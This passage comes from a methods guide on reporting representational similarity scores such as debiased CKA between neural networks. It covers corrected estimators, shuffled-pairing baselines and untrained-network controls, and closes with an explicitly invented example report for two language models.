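6. **A rival explanation.** If the claim is about learning, give the score of an untrained network or of simple features of the inputs.

For the second item, "we used a corrected CKA" is not precise enough, because legitimate corrections can estimate different quantities. On synthetic tables with a shared signal, Gröger and colleagues' calibrated score agreed with debiased CKA, but the score corrected for sampled neurons stayed near its maximum, probably because that correction also removes noise confined to single columns.

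A single random pairing does not satisfy the fourth item. Weng and colleagues base their reference value on the average of many seeded pairings and report separately where one particular pairing falls. They also describe how they generated the pairings, including a rule that no image may receive a caption identical to its own.

All six items can fit in a few lines, as in this invented example for two language models: "Debiased linear CKA was 0.31 at the best of 768 layer pairs, using 1,000 sentences from separate documents and layers 4,096 units wide. We shuffled the sentences 200 times and repeated the search each time. The highest score averaged 0.004 across shuffles, with a 95th percentile of 0.006 (p = 0.005). The same search on untrained copies of the two models gave 0.12."
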